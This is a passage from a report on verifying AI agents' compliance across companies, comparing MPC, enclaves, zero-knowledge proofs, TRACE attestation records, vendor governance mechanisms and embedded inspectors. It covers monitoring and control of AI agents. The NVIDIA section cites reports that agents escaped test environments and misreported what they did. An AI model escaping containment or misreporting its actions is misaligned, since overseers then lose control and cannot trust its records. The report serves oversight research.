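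Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol can fully prevent one kind of unfairness when half of the participants may cheat. The proof starts with two computers that exchange messages to agree on a random bit. If one stops, the other must still produce a bit, so at every round each computer has a default bit to give if the other stops then.

Before the computers exchange any messages, their two default bits are independent. By the end of an honest run the bits are the same, so some messages along the way must make them more likely to match. A cheating computer can follow the protocol up to such a point, look at its own default bit, and decide whether to stop now or one round later. Cleve shows that if the computers always agree in honest runs, some cheating strategy shifts the chance of a particular result by at least 1/(8r + 2), where r is the number of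 rounds. With ten rounds, a 50% chance becomes at least 51.2%. Extra rounds can reduce this advantage but can't remove it.

The result applies to compliance checks because a protocol that could compute every function fairly could also flip a fair coin. Cohen and Lindell (2017), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, note that without an honest majority, neither fairness nor guaranteed output delivery (every honest party gets its result whatever the cheaters do) is always possible. Some functions are exceptions, so the parties would have to find out whether the check they want to run is one of them.

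Early stopping is a bigger problem for audits than for approvals. A trading firm that wants to place an order has a reason to finish the proof, because the gateway will refuse the order without it. Two companies that jointly check last month's spending have no such incentive. If one learns that they broke the limit and then disconnects, the other has only a failed run, which a network fault could also have caused.

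An enclave can calculate both companies' verdicts at the same time, but the verdicts leave through the host machine. If one company runs that machine, it could let its own verdict through and block the other company's.

### Finding out what happened

After an alarm, an investigator needs some of the facts that the check was designed to hide. When three companies' agents sent a customer 13 emails against a limit of ten, the joint total showed the breach but not who was responsible. To determine responsibility, an investigator would have to see each company's count and any agreement on how to divide the limit.

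Distributed Sentinel's audit trail helps by recording the constraint behind each block, but someone with access to R&D's files still has to decide whether the restriction was correct. In Wu and Gong's user study, 75% of participants preferred blocking and escalating ambiguous actions to allowing them by default. Escalation requires someone authorised to see the relevant records, which is easier to arrange within one company than between two.

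Gopalakrishna's log stores each commitment and a hash of the proof. An investigator can later confirm what an agent claimed, so its operator can't plausibly deny the claim. The log contains no amounts, but each commitment fixes the amount, so the firm could reveal it later and the investigator could confirm that it is the original. This works only if the firm cooperates and has kept the random number used in the commitment.

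The log and the revealed amount would not show why the agent placed the order. To find out why, the investigator would need the agent's instructions and its record of what it had read. An order over the cap also produces no valid proof to re-examine. Gopalakrishna leaves open whether a failed proof should only stop the action or also bring in a person.

If the parties agree to open their records only after an alarm, every false alarm still exposes confidential data about a legitimate transaction. If violations were rare and the false-alarm rate was close to Distributed Sentinel's, most of the records opened would concern agents that had done nothing wrong.

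Coverage and the quality of the rule matter in much the same way for all four methods. The other conditions differ:

| | Federated check | MPC | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a breach of an agreed rule | If one silo's records and the proposed action are enough | If every party with relevant facts takes part | If every party with relevant facts sends them | If one prover has all the relevant facts |
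| Uses true data | If each silo answers honestly | If each party enters true figures | If an honest source's data arrives unaltered | If the commitment matches an honest source's record |
| Delivers the result | If the other silo replies | To all honest parties, with an honest majority and a suitable protocol | If the host passes it on | If the prover sends the proof |
| Leaves for an investigator | The silos' own records and any log of the block | The agreed output and each party's own records | Whatever the program releases or records | The claim and the commitment, without the data |

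## Who uses such checks today, and what is the alternative?

Companies can already buy software that restricts and records what their own agents do. Checks that span several organisations without pooling their data are mostly at the pilot stage. The best-documented pilots test AI models or study recommendation systems rather than check agents' emails and orders. The older alternative is to let a trusted inspector read the confidential material. This became more common in late 2026, when two leading AI developers gave outside evaluators access to their internal work.

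### What AI vendors already sell

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use, using documentation from four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) that Ansari saved in May 2026. A rating of "currently deployable" means that a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, which is a lower bar than satisfying a regulator.

Ansari also judges each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as the company that deploys a model or the person who uses it. Some combinations don't apply to some mechanisms. These are the five mechanisms closest to the methods for checking agents:

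| Mechanism | Readiness | Vendors that offer it, of three studied closely | Adversaries: adequate / partial / inadequate protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in code that limit an agent's actions | Currently deployable | 3 | 2 / 4 / 3 |
| Signed tool calls and agent traces | Currently deployable | 2 | 5 / 4 / 0 |
| Attestation that a model ran in an enclave | Near-term (2–3 years) | 1 | 2 / 6 / 1 |
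| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D (5–10 years) | 0 | 0 / 6 / 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires R&D (5–10 years) | 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 |

None of the four vendors sells zero-knowledge proofs that a model ran correctly. Ansari attributes this to the time and computing power these proofs need for the largest models. The estimate of five to ten years may be too long, because the documentation predates the systems that Attestable and Anthropic announced in August and November. But a fast prototype can take years to become a dependable product.

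The obstacle to using enclaves is commercial. Google rents out protected machines, but customers who use its Gemini models through the ordinary interface can't ask for an attestation. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such an option. Ansari thinks vendors could adapt existing technology within two or three years if a regulator required it.

Ansari's rating overstates how useful signed tool calls are to outsiders. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs the model's requests to use tools. When a customer's software sends this material back to continue a task, the vendor can confirm that nobody has altered it. An auditor who wants independent proof of where a tool call came from needs a stronger kind of signature, which no vendor offers. A second rater, who reassessed seven of the 20 mechanisms, scored this one a step lower than Ansari did.

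Secure multiparty computation and federated checks are not among the 20. Ansari also warns that the high ratings depend on a cooperative deployer, which two companies checking each other can't safely assume they have.

### NVIDIA's platform watches one operator's agents

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design for running agents under supervision, in September 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). One part, the open-source software OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox. The other part, Sentry, runs on a separate chip that handles the machine's network traffic. In NVIDIA's newest server design, this chip sits on the only path between the agent and its model.

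Sentry combines an agent's interactions, its tool use and the policy decisions about it into one activity record. NVIDIA says it can also contain a threat within milliseconds. The separate chip is meant to keep monitoring independent of the agent, so an agent that took over the main processor should still be unable to rewrite Sentry's records. NVIDIA points to recent reports from several AI labs that agents had escaped their test environments and that some had misreported what they did.

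This helps with actions that avoid the check, at least on the machines it covers. But the organisation that runs the agents also runs the chip and holds the records, so the platform suits singular governance, where one organisation controls everything. A business partner who doubted that organisation would need further evidence, such as an attestation, to rely on its records.

### OpenMined's pilots: from LinkedIn to Gemini

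OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, open-source software that lets outsiders run calculations on data they can't see. Its pilots show how such a check works when institutions have to agree on it.

The first followed the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, which the terrorist streamed live on Facebook. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter later backed a project to study how online platforms' algorithms might promote extremist content. According to OpenMined's case study for the UK government, OpenMined installed PySyft at the video site DailyMotion and at LinkedIn, and four outside researchers queried logs of how users interacted with the recommendation systems. The researchers developed their code on mock data with the same structure as the real data, which stayed on the platforms' infrastructure. They received only results protected by differential privacy,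 within a privacy budget that each platform set.

The project ended in November 2023. The first researcher produced descriptive statistics for the others to build on, but the case study contains no conclusions about extremist content. The project's main result is that outsiders got answers from data they could not otherwise have used. OpenMined concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That goes too far, because according to the same case study, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The platforms also controlled how much the researchers could learn.

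In the second pilot, in 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The aim was for each side to keep its own material secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

1. Each organisation puts its confidential material on its own server, along with a mock version that the other side may see.
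2. A researcher writes the test using the mock versions.
3. Both organisations review the code, check the enclave's attestation and sign their approval.
4. The real material goes to the enclave in encrypted form, and the test runs there.
5. The enclave sends the results to the people authorised to see them and shuts down.

The pilot tested the procedure using stand-ins for the confidential material, so no real secret was at risk. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's data. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* gives a different impression by saying that the model weights remained private to Anthropic and the dataset to AISI.

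With everyone on the same call, the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 96% or so of the time setting up, reviewing and approving what was a very small test. They asked for a simpler sign that the enclave was genuine, like the padlock in a web browser. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, an account by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, similarly reports that even when the enclave worked as intended, organisations struggled to interpret its guarantees and agree on how to apply the rules. Half an hour is acceptable for an annual audit, but for agents that act every few seconds, the companies would have to approve a program once and reuse it many times.

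The third pilot involved real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2026, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it first, using unpublished prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

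Google had previously relied on contracts and a promise not to log the prompts. The enclave adds technical evidence that the developer hasn't seen the questions. However, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators were protecting their prompts from the company that operated the machine. An enclave's weakness against physical attack matters most in that situation. The two announcements describe the method but don't give the model's scores.

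This is much the same arrangement as Attestable Audits, with a commercial model instead of an open one. It shows that a large company's lawyers and security staff will accept a joint computation on secret material. But the test still used a fixed set of questions, whereas a check on the Titan email needs a fact about a contract that could lapse tomorrow. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes another demonstration with OpenMined, in which outside evaluators could query a non-public training dataset. That demonstration also concerned how a model was made, not what an agent did.

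### TRACE: a common format for evidence

Companies need a shared format to exchange evidence about their agents. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to provide one. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would provide neutral governance for it.

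A TRACE record is a signed file backed by an enclave's attestation. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own description of the draft, lists its contents:

- the agent's identity and the model it used, with a hash of the model's weights;
- the hardware and a measurement of the program running on it;
- a hash of the policy, and whether the software was enforcing it;
- the sensitivity of the data;
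- the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript;
- how and where someone built the software.

Anyone who receives the record can check it without contacting the company that issued it. This makes it more useful between organisations than an ordinary log, whose reliability depends on whoever kept it.

The project also publishes a program that produces these records. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes it as a gateway between an agent and its tools. Before handling any traffic, the gateway records measurements of its own code and policy in the attestation. It then allows each tool call, blocks it or removes part of it. For each call, the record gives the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, but not the content. A buyer could confirm that a supplier's agent made three calls under an agreed policy without seeing their content, though the buyer would learn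 which tools the supplier uses.

The checker has to read the record carefully, because the gateway can produce a signed record without hardware proof on a machine that lacks suitable hardware. In "advisory" mode, the gateway also logs forbidden calls but lets them through.

Siddique (2026), an executive at OPAQUE, acknowledges in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a record covers only the gateway. If a supplier's agent calls a buyer's database, the record can show that the call went out and which policy allowed it, but not what the database did with it. Extending the attestation to the other side is future work. The general limits of attestation also apply, including that it can't show whether the policy was the right one.

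The limit on policy matters most for context-fragmented violations. Suppose marketing's agent had sent the Titan email through such a gateway. Marketing's policy contained no restriction on Titan, so the record would accurately show that an approved program had enforced an approved policy and allowed the message. Similarly, three companies that each spent $90 against a joint limit of $250 could exchange flawless records despite having exceeded the limit together. TRACE makes one organisation's evidence credible to another, but someone still has to combine the facts that decide whether a rule was broken.

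TRACE is also very new. The specification is a draft, and the gateway is a preview that may change before its first full release. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but download counts include repeated and automated installations, so they are a poor measure of how many companies rely on the records. The developers have tested their verification software on genuine attestations from AMD and Intel machines in commercial clouds. A public log, which would let people other than a record's holder check the record, is still in development.

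A related idea, at an earlier stage, is meant for cases where a company may want to run an agent on its own machines, close to its confidential records, while the model's developer wants to keep the weights secret. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a proposed format called the Weight Custody Manifest, in which a key service unlocks the weights only for an enclave running approved software. In a demonstration, the service released the key to the approved program and refused it to a modified one. But the attestations were simulated and the key was a placeholder, so the demonstration tested only the rule for releasing the key, not whether the weights would stay secret.

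### What does the law require?

European law encourages organisations to disclose less, but it doesn't oblige them to use any of these tools for agents. The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company a reason to share a yes-or-no answer instead of a copy of somebody's file. The article doesn't name a technology, so a company might comply by deleting a few columns from a spreadsheet before sharing it. The principle also covers only personal data, which usually excludes the name of a secret project or the size of a firm's order.

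Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 creates the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app in which people can keep official credentials. Recital 14 says that member states should build privacy-preserving technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs into the wallet. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself, and this one concerns people's credentials, not companies' records of what their AI agents did.

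In the United States, NIST is working with OpenMined on AI evaluations that protect both developers' models and other organisations' data. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. For now, a company that wants a partner to use one of these methods will probably have to require that in their contract.

### Letting a trusted inspector in

The alternative is to let carefully chosen people read the confidential records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

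OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The case for inspectors is strong because they can do much of what the technical methods can't. Within one company, an inspector can compare figures with the original documents and trace a breach to its cause, as a central checker could. An inspector can also ask an engineer why a day is missing from the log. By reading the email alongside Titan's files, an inspector could judge whether "Improved login security" reveals the project. The company doesn't have to convert its rules into code or agree on a log format with anyone for any of this.

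Bank examiners have long read the confidential records of competing banks, and the banks accept this because the examiners have a legal duty of secrecy and the backing of a supervisory authority. If the main worry is that an organisation will enter false data or leave something out, a competent inspector with full access probably protects better than a flawless proof about the data the organisation chose to supply.

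Each of these arrangements opens up only one company, which is their main weakness for oversight across organisations. An inspector at a buyer can't see the supplier's information. METR has people working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but under separate arrangements, and each company presumably expects its secrets to be kept from the other. To find the three $90 purchases, an inspector would need access to all three companies and permission to combine the information from each. Bank supervisors have authority over many banks at once, but there is no equivalent for ordinary companies whose agents trade with one another. A small supplier could also hardly host a team of inspectors for every customer.

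Inspectors are also too slow to approve every message before it leaves, but they can review a sample afterwards or examine the program that makes the decisions. They work on terms the host has agreed to, so a company with something to hide might never invite them.

The inspectors' secrets need protection too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust if the company under examination can see what they are doing. An inspector who works on a developer's systems may reveal the test questions just by running them. The double-blind pilot with Gemini addressed this problem, but giving inspectors employee-like access could make it worse.

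A more general objection is what researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) call the recursive oversight problem. Parties that appoint an overseer because they don't trust one another must then all trust the overseer. A leak from an inspector with access to three companies would harm all three, and appointing somebody to oversee the inspector would raise the same question of trust about that person.

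Defenders of inspection can reply that institutions manage this risk without eliminating it. Inspectors can lose their careers for a leak, and OpenAI's choice of four organisations gives each some chance of noticing what another missed. The technical methods also require some trust. An enclave's users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Siddique suggests that commercial authorities might vouch for TRACE records, but concedes that this would concentrate trust again. Zero-knowledge proofs and MPC do the most to remove the overseer from the calculation, but somebody still has to vouch for the data that goes into it.
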